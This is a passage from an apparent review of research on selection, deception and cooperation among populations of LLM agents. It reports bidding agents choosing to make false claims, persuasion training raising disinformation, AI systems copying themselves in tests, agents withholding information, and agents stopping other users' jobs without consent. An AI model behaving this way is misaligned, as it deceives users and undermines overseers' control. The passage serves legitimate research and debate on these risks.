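Boudry and Friederich's main evidence that selection need not produce selfishness comes from dogs. Breeders selected many breeds for obedience and killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing. Lewontin's conditions all held, yet the dogs became tamer. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat AI systems in much the same way, weeding out those that show signs of deceit or a hunger for power. They warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, because breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

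Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals gives false reassurance. Farmers breed animals for traits such as fur colour and the taste of milk, which don't affect whether the animals can be controlled. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system get around its controls. This argument fits cows better than dogs, since many dog breeders selected for obedience.

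Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. However, a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that can spend money and edit code has many more ways to use its ability, so decades of experience with chess programs are weak evidence about whether such an agent would become harder to control as it improves.

The two sides also disagree about deception. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry compares language models with a moth whose wing pattern fools predators. The pattern is deceptive in the biological sense because it helps the moth's genes spread. He argues that a language model gains nothing comparable from producing a false statement, since misleading someone does not affect whether anyone copies the model. He thinks models produce such statements because they learned from human writing, in which people often deceive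 one another.

Whether a successful lie affects which agents are copied depends on how people use them. If a company renews the sales agents that close deals and drops the rest, a false claim that closes a deal helps determine which agents remain. Boudry also says that today's systems sit idle until someone asks them for something, which describes chatbots better than agents that a company leaves running for days.

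### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often call them incompletely domesticated. By this test, AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry respond that this picture assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry compares them to medieval farmers, who produced new crops through thousands of separate and often unconscious choices. He adds that many breeders with different tastes should select for different traits, which makes it less likely that all the systems will become selfish. This protection is weaker where nearly all users want the same thing, such as a low price.

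PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's case as a letter in July 2026, with a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even careful breeders can fail, because as AI systems become more complex, people will be able to judge them only by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but replies that breeders relied on outward traits for thousands of years. His own paper with Friederich shows how that could go wrong, since potato breeders sometimes reactivated a dormant gene and ended up with a poisonous variety.

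Müller and colleagues also note that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, sometimes without being explicitly told to. They do not attribute this to evolution, but they think it could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin.

Both sides agree that agents reproducing outside human control would be dangerous and hard to eliminate. Any imperfect attempt to delete them would leave behind those best at avoiding deletion, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents. Müller and colleagues consider the possible harm so great that governments should act before the evidence is complete. Boudry objects that precaution has downsides too, citing opposition to nuclear power.

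Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how close the danger is, which neither side has a way to measure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether a system can create new copies or instances, whether changes to it persist, whether anything generates variation, whether rewards or market success select among the variants, and whether it has access to outside resources such as cloud computers. A system could have only some of these properties. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, produces lasting variation and selects among the results, but it depends on a program that people wrote and run.

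### Selection and mutation bias

A harmful trait can spread through mutation bias as well as through selection. Hendrycks refers to the Price equation, which separates selection from every other source of change in a population's average trait:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is agent i's trait, such as how often it exaggerates, and wᵢ is the number of agents it contributes to the next round, counting itself if it stays. The average of wᵢ is w̄, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait. The covariance, Cov, measures selection, which is whether agents with more of the trait contribute more agents to the next round. The last term is the average of wᵢ Δzᵢ, where Δzᵢ is the difference in the trait between agent i and the agents it contributes. This term covers mutation bias and anything an agent learns between rounds.

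Suppose four of ten sales agents exaggerate. Exaggerators leave 1.5 copies each and honest agents leave two thirds of a copy each, so the next round has six exaggerators and four honest agents. Selection has raised the share of exaggerators from 40% to 60%. Now suppose the model that writes the copies also tends to make prompts more boastful, which turns half the copies of honest agents into exaggerators. The next round then has eight exaggerators, and this mutation bias accounts for the increase from 60% to 80%.

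The covariance also shows how a trait can spread without helping the agents that have it. If exaggerators happen to be cheaper to run, and companies copy the cheapest agents, exaggeration will become more common even if it never wins a sale. Biologists call such traits correlated, and selection on one also changes the other.

### An experiment with arithmetic agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested how market competition affects populations of 20 agents. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents all ran on the same fixed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking turned off, and differed only in their prompts.

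Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens. The other charged one unit for each token an agent wrote and had no fine for mistakes. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and the experimenters replaced it. They picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of that survivor's prompt for the new agent.

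These rules put strong pressure on the first agents. In the market with fines, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right to break even. The average agent began at 37%, and at that rate it would lose 215 units a round and go bankrupt in about five rounds. In the market with token charges, the break-even point was 100 tokens per answer, and the average agent began by using 309.

The agents had no memory, received no feedback, and had no information about the payment rule or the possibility of going bankrupt. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the rules either, so neither it nor the agents could plan to exploit the market.

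Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition, with no payments or bankruptcies, to measure mutation bias. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with variations on randomly chosen prompts. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition. A founding line is one of the 20 original agents together with its descendants.

| | Fines for wrong answers | Charges for tokens | Neutral |
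|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding lines left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share held by the largest line | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Each market produced agents with the traits it paid for. The market that charged for tokens also produced agents that got nine out of ten answers wrong, although it paid no more for wrong answers than for right ones. Accuracy fell because the model does better on long sums when it writes out its working, which takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it comes from the model rather than from selection.

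The prompts show how this happened. By the end, agents in the market with fines had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while agents in the other market had "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", though nobody had asked for either kind of prompt.

Selection may not account for all of this, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. That rise varied so much between runs that it could be chance, but Claude may also tend to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them. If it does, this mutation bias accounts for some of the 57-point rise in the market with fines, though probably less than half, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents per round and so gave the bias fewer chances to act. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition (94% versus 67%). Token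 use was not significantly higher, so the data do not show that selection made these agents write more.

The evidence of selection is clearer in the market that charged for tokens. It replaced 1.99 agents per round, almost exactly as many as the neutral condition, but its agents finished 57 points less accurate. Any bias in the rewriting would have had the opposite effect. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Agents were still under pressure at that point, when the average agent used 160 tokens per answer and lost 60 units a round.

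The experiment supports the premises that agents can vary and inherit traits, and that competition can change a population without any agent trying to win. It only partly supports the premise about selfish traits. Pilgrim and colleagues say that the behaviour of cheap agents with useless answers resembles selfish behaviour as Hendrycks defines it. But none of the agents deceived anyone or sought power, and a customer who checked the answers would have stopped paying for them.

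The premise that people do not control the selection remains untested. Pilgrim and colleagues set the prices, decided who would be copied and wrote the instruction for varying the prompts, so they were breeders. Their result is still a problem for the optimistic view of breeding, because it shows that people who select for one trait can get another they never wanted. Most companies pay for tokens, and many cannot check every answer.

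It is unclear how often this would happen elsewhere. The experiment used one model and one type of task, in which the link between working and accuracy was already well known, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted some settings in a pilot. Their agents never traded or communicated. A market that priced both accuracy and tokens might have avoided the collapse, but the experiment did not test one.

### Agents that learn to mislead

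An agent can also pick up a harmful habit without being replaced. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o played the client, which saw only the bidders' statements and chose a winner. A second copy of GPT-4o checked those statements against the private profiles and counted how many were false.

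After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Six models took part, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the agents won 2% to 10% of contracts before the rewrite and 20% to 48% afterwards, though their real abilities had not changed.

Most of the deception that Ying and colleagues say emerges from competition was there from the start. The agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any rewriting, and in 90% to 98% afterwards. The share of turns containing a false claim also rose, by 12 to 20 percentage points. The agents often stated in their reflections that they were choosing to deceive, so not all of the false claims were honest mistakes.

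Ying and colleagues also told some agents to aim for honesty when they revised their instructions. Gemini then won every contract, but this is poor evidence about how honest agents fare, because the guidance had not made it honest. Gemini and Kimi K2 each made more than five distinct false claims per session under this guidance, compared with about 3.7 after unguided rewriting, although fewer of their turns contained a false claim.

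Tests of strategies in new settings give better evidence that deception has an advantage. Ying and colleagues took instructions that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen3-Max won every time with instructions developed under encouragement to deceive, while Qwen3-Max won 67% of the time with instructions from the honest path. A general method of overselling may transfer easily, whereas an honest bid depends on what the bidder can offer.

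Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, a term from biology for a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once most of a population follows it. Their experiment could not test this because it had no population in which successful bidders replaced unsuccessful ones, and each agent rewrote its instructions only once.

### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. In one method, they trained the model on the version most of the simulated people preferred. In another, they also trained it to predict the reasons those people gave.

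Both methods usually made the models more persuasive and less truthful. After being trained to predict reasons, Qwen won 57.5% of social media comparisons against its untrained version, and the share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but from a low base. One of the trained model's posts gave a bombing's death toll as 80, when the reported figure was 78. Llama's sales pitches improved by about six points, while misrepresentation rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%.

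Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% as its posts became more popular, so winning more approval does not always involve more falsehood. Training improved Qwen's sales by half a point at most, yet its misrepresentation increased, so some of the harm may come from the training itself and not from what the audience liked. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would help to separate the two, as the neutral condition did for Pilgrim and colleagues.

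The gains in persuasion did carry over to people. In 925 comparisons, human judges preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56.2% of the time.

These studies differ in what could change and in what determined which changes lasted:

| | What changed | How the change carried forward | What determined what lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts across a population | New agents received variations on profitable agents' prompts | Profit and bankruptcy |
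| Ying and colleagues | One agent's prompt | The agent kept its own revision | The agent's reflection on a session |
| El and Zou | One model's weights | The model trained on preferred messages | A simulated audience's votes |

The difference matters for early detection. An agent that learns to mislead may reveal this in its reasoning, as the bidders did, and a developer can inspect its revised instructions. In the arithmetic market, no agent planned to mislead, and the problem was visible only in the population's accuracy and in which prompts survived.

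In a real market the two processes could reinforce each other. A sales agent might learn from its lost deals to exaggerate, and its owner might then make copies of the agent because it sells well. None of these experiments combined the two processes, so they don't show how fast such a habit would spread or whether honest agents could compete with agents that exaggerate.

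## Whether cooperation survives from one generation of agents to the next

When a developer chooses which agents to copy by their individual scores, coding agents that write up their repairs for others are copied less often than those that don't. This assumes that agents meet at random and know nothing about one another's past. If agents can see who has helped before, they can help only those agents, and selection may then favour cooperation.

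In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether cooperation survives over ten generations of agents. They define cooperation as acting for mutual benefit even though each agent could gain at the others' expense.

### Helping agents that have helped others

Two agents that meet repeatedly can trade favours, which is direct reciprocity. Under indirect reciprocity, an agent helps a stranger to earn a good reputation, which makes other strangers more likely to help it later. Researchers study indirect reciprocity with the donor game. In each round, one agent, the donor, can give up an amount c so that another agent, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. If agents take both roles equally often, they all gain when they all help, but each donor keeps c by refusing.

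Image scoring is a simple reputation rule for this game. An agent's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and donors help only recipients with a high enough score. Suppose nearly every agent follows this rule, a donor knows the recipient's score with probability q, and donors help when they don't know it. Over one turn in each role, a rule-follower pays c and receives b. A free rider pays nothing, but receives b only from donors that don't know its score, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Rule-followers do better if

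b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to qb > c.

Suppose helping another agent has a cost of 1 and gives the recipient a benefit of 2, and let q be the probability that a free rider is refused help. For cooperation to survive, q must exceed one half. If q is 0.8, a rule-follower earns 1 and a free rider earns 0.4. If q drops to 0.3, the free rider earns 1.4 and its strategy spreads.

Agents that help everybody can undermine this arrangement. When there are no free riders, these agents earn the same as the rule-followers, so their numbers can grow by chance. But they never refuse to help a free rider. In the example with q = 0.8, a free rider earns 0.4 plus 1.6 times the share of agents that help everybody. Once that share passes 37.5%, free riders earn more than anyone else.

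Another flaw of image scoring is that an agent loses standing when it refuses to help a free rider. Vallinder and Hughes describe eight more elaborate rules that can keep cooperation stable. Under all eight, agents must refuse to help recipients with a bad reputation, and an agent with a good reputation keeps it when it does so.

Agents running on different models could also disagree about each other's reputations, and so about who deserves help. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) finds that most model families are moving from image scoring towards a rule that supports more cooperation. But nearly all the models also judged donors partly by the gender and cultural background that the donors' names suggested.

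### The donor game over ten generations

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, each population had 12 agents, all running on the same fixed model. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource and wrote a one-sentence strategy. Only these strategies could change from one generation to the next.

The agents then played 12 rounds in random pairs, alternating between donor and recipient. The donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity, and the agents didn't know how many rounds there would be. A donor could see what share of its resources the recipient had given away in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. Vallinder and Hughes didn't build in a reputation score, so the agents had to interpret this record themselves.

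The six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents received the survivors' strategies and scores and were told to modify this advice to create their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations, five times for each model.

Small differences in generosity have large effects in this game, because every donated unit doubles and the recipient can pass it on. If all agents always gave away 25% of what they had, they would finish with an average of about 53 units. At 50% they would finish with about 394, and at 100% with 30,720.

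| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average resources over ten generations | Rose strongly in three of five runs | Rose in several runs, then crashed | Fell slightly in all five runs |
| Change in share donated per generation, best run | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |
| Effect of allowing punishment | Somewhat more resources | Far fewer resources | Little change |
| Encounters in which donors punished | 0.06% | 14.29% | 1.65% |

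The lower half of the table comes from a second version of the game, in which a donor could spend some of its own resources to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents used this option so often that they made one another poorer. Claude agents used it in only about one encounter in 1,700, so if it helped them, it did so mainly as a threat. Their improvement could also be due to chance, because there were five runs and the results varied so much.

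The strategies became more elaborate over the generations. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to give 40% at first, then the average of the three donations it could see, but never less than 10% or more than 70%. An agent in the tenth generation opened with 62%, then gave a weighted average of the three donations plus 19 percentage points, up to a maximum of 89%. If all three donations had been 60%, it would give 79%, so agents with this strategy would push one another's donations up. A recipient that had given nothing would still get 25%, a much milder penalty than the refusal in the theory.

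Some of the added detail had no effect. The same strategy called for larger donations in the last 14% of rounds, but the agent couldn't tell which rounds those were because it didn't know how long the game was. GPT-4o's strategies also grew longer, but in the published example the opening donation fell from 20% to 6%.

### What the donor game leaves open

The condition qb > c does not explain why the models differed, because the game easily met it for all three. Donors knew the recipient's last donation in every round but the first, and each unit they gave was worth two to the recipient. The condition describes when cooperation that is already widespread can resist a few free riders, and a population may never reach that level of cooperation.

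Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful Claude runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. This is consistent with a threshold, but with only five runs, there is a one in ten chance that the three successful runs would have the three most generous starts even if starting generosity made no difference.

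The experiment also does not show how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This mutation bias could account for some of the trend in each model. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this, and Pilgrim and colleagues cite it as a reason for including a condition without selection in their arithmetic market. Choosing the six survivors at random would add such a condition to Vallinder and Hughes's experiment.

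The agents also knew the rules, including that the best-performing half would survive. New agents could reason about which advice to follow, so strategies might have improved through that reasoning and not because worse ones were eliminated. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had no such information about the rules. Because every agent in a population ran on the same model, the results also don't show whether Claude's generous strategies would survive among agents that run on other models.

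### Newer models and other games

The three models in the donor game date from 2024, and later studies of newer models have mostly used other games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two-player game that the two coders face. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes, then turned them into code. A simulation started with 12 agents and repeatedly replaced one with a copy of a successful agent, until all 12 had the same attitude.

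With four agents of each attitude, aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and one move in ten went wrong at random, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance, so selection gave cooperation little protection.

GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. Zúñiga Bolívar interprets this as a sign that cooperation changes between model generations. But GPT-4o had also favoured cooperation in an earlier study that used the same simulation, so the difference may come from the game instead. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* is consistent with this explanation. It reports that cooperation persisted among 50 GPT-4o agents whose prompts evolved over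 100 generations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though its stability depended on the language of the prompts and on which agents met. Agents in a repeated game can respond directly to a partner's defection, which agents in the donor game could not do.

Vallinder and Hughes also contributed to *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, June 2026). It reports that prompts collapsed into defection when agents survived by individual success, but stayed cooperative when whole groups survived or failed together.

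### Large groups and large populations

Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and each wrote its strategies in advance as code. The agents played three games: contributing to a common fund, preventing a disaster, and harvesting a shared resource that regrows. Users then tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more.

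| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public-spirited users at the end, common fund | 40% | 11% |
| Public-spirited users at the end, disaster | 18% | 9% |
| Public-spirited users at the end, shared resource | 56% | 19% |
| Welfare, common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Welfare, disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Welfare, shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best. Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some consisted entirely of public-spirited agents, whose high earnings led others to copy them. If half the users are public-spirited, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely public-spirited by chance, but practically no group of 64 will. The incentives in the common-fund game also changed with group size. An agent got back half of each unit it contributed in a group of four, but only a thirty-second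 in a group of 64. The agents were also anonymous, so none could earn a reputation.

A larger population can have the opposite effect if the groups within it stay small. Huynh and colleagues had groups of six agents contribute to a fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of its target, a disaster might destroy everything the agents had kept. The researchers tested five models in single-model and mixed groups, then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners.

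In a population of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, Qwen3-235B. When the risk of disaster was 90%, groups met the target in 47% of games under this kind of selection, compared with 76% when the models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share, as long as the risk was at least 50%. Within a group, agents that contribute less earn more. But when agents are spread over many groups, those in groups that meet the target can earn more than those in groups that fail.

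A single unreliable agent could make a dependable group fail. Six Gemini agents met the target in every game, while six Qwen agents almost never did. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had not contributed enough extra to cover the shortfall. Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to contribute a little more than its share, and groups of Claude agents could still meet the target with a Qwen agent among them.

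### Whether more capable models cooperate more

More capable models do not reliably cooperate more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models and found cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones cooperated about 70% of the time and the smaller ones about 40%. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across generations of OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across generations of Google's Flash models.

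An average cooperation rate can also obscure when a model stops cooperating. In a ten-round game, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round.

The evidence on whether reasoning reduces cooperation is mixed. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* reports that reasoning models cooperated less across six games, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that they free-rode more. But van Erven (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained for reasoning did better than general models of similar size in a game about a shared resource. *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, found that recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas whether or not they reasoned first.

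Some apparent cooperation is habit. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, four of the five models kept contributing when the risk of disaster was zero, although this helped nobody. Three could usually identify which of two strategies would earn more, yet hardly changed their contributions as the risk changed. Models respond more to their partners' behaviour than to risk. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

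Agents can fail to help each other even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave each of ten agents information that the others needed and told them all to maximise the group's revenue. Groups running on OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would allow, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work once it had the information. When a program made the requests and the agents only had to answer, o3 completed only 15%.

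Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini withheld information. This conclusion fits o3 better than o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests under normal conditions. When a program made the requests, o3-mini's task completion fell to 17% of the possible total, but the large number of automatic requests may have changed how the agents behaved. A small payment for sharing improved results for the models that withheld information.

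### When each user has a separate agent

Most of these games give an agent two or three moves. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested newer models in settings closer to office work. Several users shared a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Either a single coordinator served every user, or each user had a separate agent that could message the other agents. The models were fixed and nothing passed from one trial to the next, so the experiment tests how agents cooperate now but not whether cooperation would last.

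The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result. For the clinic, it instead shows how often each arrangement found an urgent patient a slot in time and rebooked the patient who had to move.

| | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
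| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

With group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Greed explains only part of this. In the computing task, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. With group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not entered its context before it ordered. Messaging could even lower success. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 69.5% of the time when they could message one another and 81% when they could not, perhaps because agents without messaging still had shared patient notes.

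Other behaviour looks more like conflict. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did. Trials with such interference usually had higher group scores than trials of the same scenario without it. A developer who kept the highest-scoring teams might therefore end up with agents that interfere with other users' jobs.

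The coordinator saw every user's request and had no rival to bargain with, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of missing information from the effect of divided loyalties. The remedies suggest that the agents often failed because they coordinated poorly, not because they were unwilling to help. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's separate agents from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator. In the computing task, adding an agent to direct the others helped teams of every size. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed trials and blocked each agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the block. Each fix needs someone with authority over all the agents, and there may be no such person when users bring their own agents to a shared service.

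## How agents settle on shared conventions

Two coding agents that leave each other notes on their repairs have to put them where the other will look. A file in the project folder works as well as a comment in the code, but if each agent picks a different place, neither finds the other's notes. Once both use the same place, neither gains by changing. A convention is a shared choice like this, which each agent follows because the others do. The textbook example is the side of the road people drive on. Either side works equally well, and Anagnou and Salge (2026) note in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that each country's choice depended on historical precedent.

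*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defines a convention as the outcome everyone expects when two or more actions would do equally well. It cites the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote the classic account of conventions in 1969. Unlike in a social dilemma, no one is tempted to defect. Nobody needs to punish a driver for choosing the wrong side of the road, because that choice already puts the driver at risk.

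Agreement on a convention differs from agreement on a correct answer. If ten agents all say that 7 × 8 is 56, they agree because each can work it out alone, and they would do so again if an experimenter restarted them. Drivers who started over might settle on the other side of the road. Two of the tests that Anagnou and Salge propose for norms therefore also work for conventions. An experimenter can stop the agents from affecting one another and see whether the agreement disappears, then run the population again and see whether it can settle on something else. Anagnou and Salge give an example from over 300 Indian villages, where almost everyone in a village divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but similar villages used different terms.

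### The naming game

Researchers study how conventions form with the naming game, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Luc Steels, one of the three authors of the PNAS warning about evolvable AI. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, set out the classic rules:

1. Every agent starts with an empty list of names for the same object.
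2. The program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a listener.
3. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
4. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it.

Suppose agent A invents the name "dax" and says it to B, who adds it to its list. C then invents "wug" and says it to B, who now has both names. When B next says "dax" to A, A recognises it, so B deletes "wug". Only C still uses "wug", and C will drop it after hearing "dax" twice, unless it passes "wug" on first. In large groups, the number of names grows, then the agents' lists begin to overlap, and then one name rapidly takes over. The number of interactions this takes grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents, so a group four times as large needs eight times as many interactions, or twice as many per agent.

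De Nobili and colleagues replaced the listener's check in step 4 with a yes-or-no answer from a language model. Groups of 150 agents on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, reached agreement. Agents on Phi-3 14B often said no to names they already had, and at the lowest randomness setting they had still not agreed after 175,000 interactions. This may be because the prompt asked whether to add the name to the list, and "no" is a sensible answer if the name is already there.

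### Twenty-four agents and ten names

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports the best-known experiment with language models. Each population had 24 agents, all running on the same fixed model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters at the same time. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

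Each agent could see its last five interactions, including its partners' choices and its own score. This memory was the only part of an agent that could change. A name spread when a partner saw it, and no agent left the population or was copied. The prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a population, so the agents had a reason to match their current partner but none to seek agreement across the group.

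Populations of agents running on Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on one letter by the fifteenth round, after at most a few dozen interactions per agent. Populations running on Llama 2 70B took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed at a similar speed, and populations choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement.

The payoffs help explain why a lead tends to grow. If 60% of agents use M and 40% use Q, an agent that picks M earns 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 points on average, and an agent that picks Q earns 10. The agents did not need to calculate this, because two simple habits are almost enough to produce agreement. In tests with two letters, Llama 3.1 repeated a successful choice 99.4% of the time and switched after a single failure 97.3% of the time.

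### Biases that appear only in groups

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, although interchangeable letters should each do so about equally often. This happened even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, which showed no significant preference when an agent had no memory yet.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how agents with no initial preference can come to favor one convention, using Llama 3.1 and the letters Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, the model picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. The second choice was also balanced, but by the third, M had risen to 56.3% because the model responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q switched back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M switched back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing one agent with an empty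 memory would not reveal this difference, but such histories arise constantly in a population, and each extra M makes the next one more likely.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, the same research group (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) later tested how this depends on population size. They measured how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words after every possible history, then simulated agents that chose according to these probabilities. This made it practical to study very large populations. The simulations closely matched populations of real language-model agents.

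The words came from a benchmark of social stereotypes. For the pair "her" and "his", single agents on all four models had nearly identical tendencies. But populations of agents on Qwen's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4 settled on "her", while those on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his". A group can also reverse its members' preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay".

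Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100, and every time with 1,000. For every combination of model and word pair that could reach agreement, the same word always won above a certain population size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, found a similar pattern in a naming game with no reward. Eight GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat" settled on different words in different runs, while 800 agents consistently settled on "Cat". In Tanaka's model, a listener shifts its beliefs a fraction α of the way towards the word it hears:

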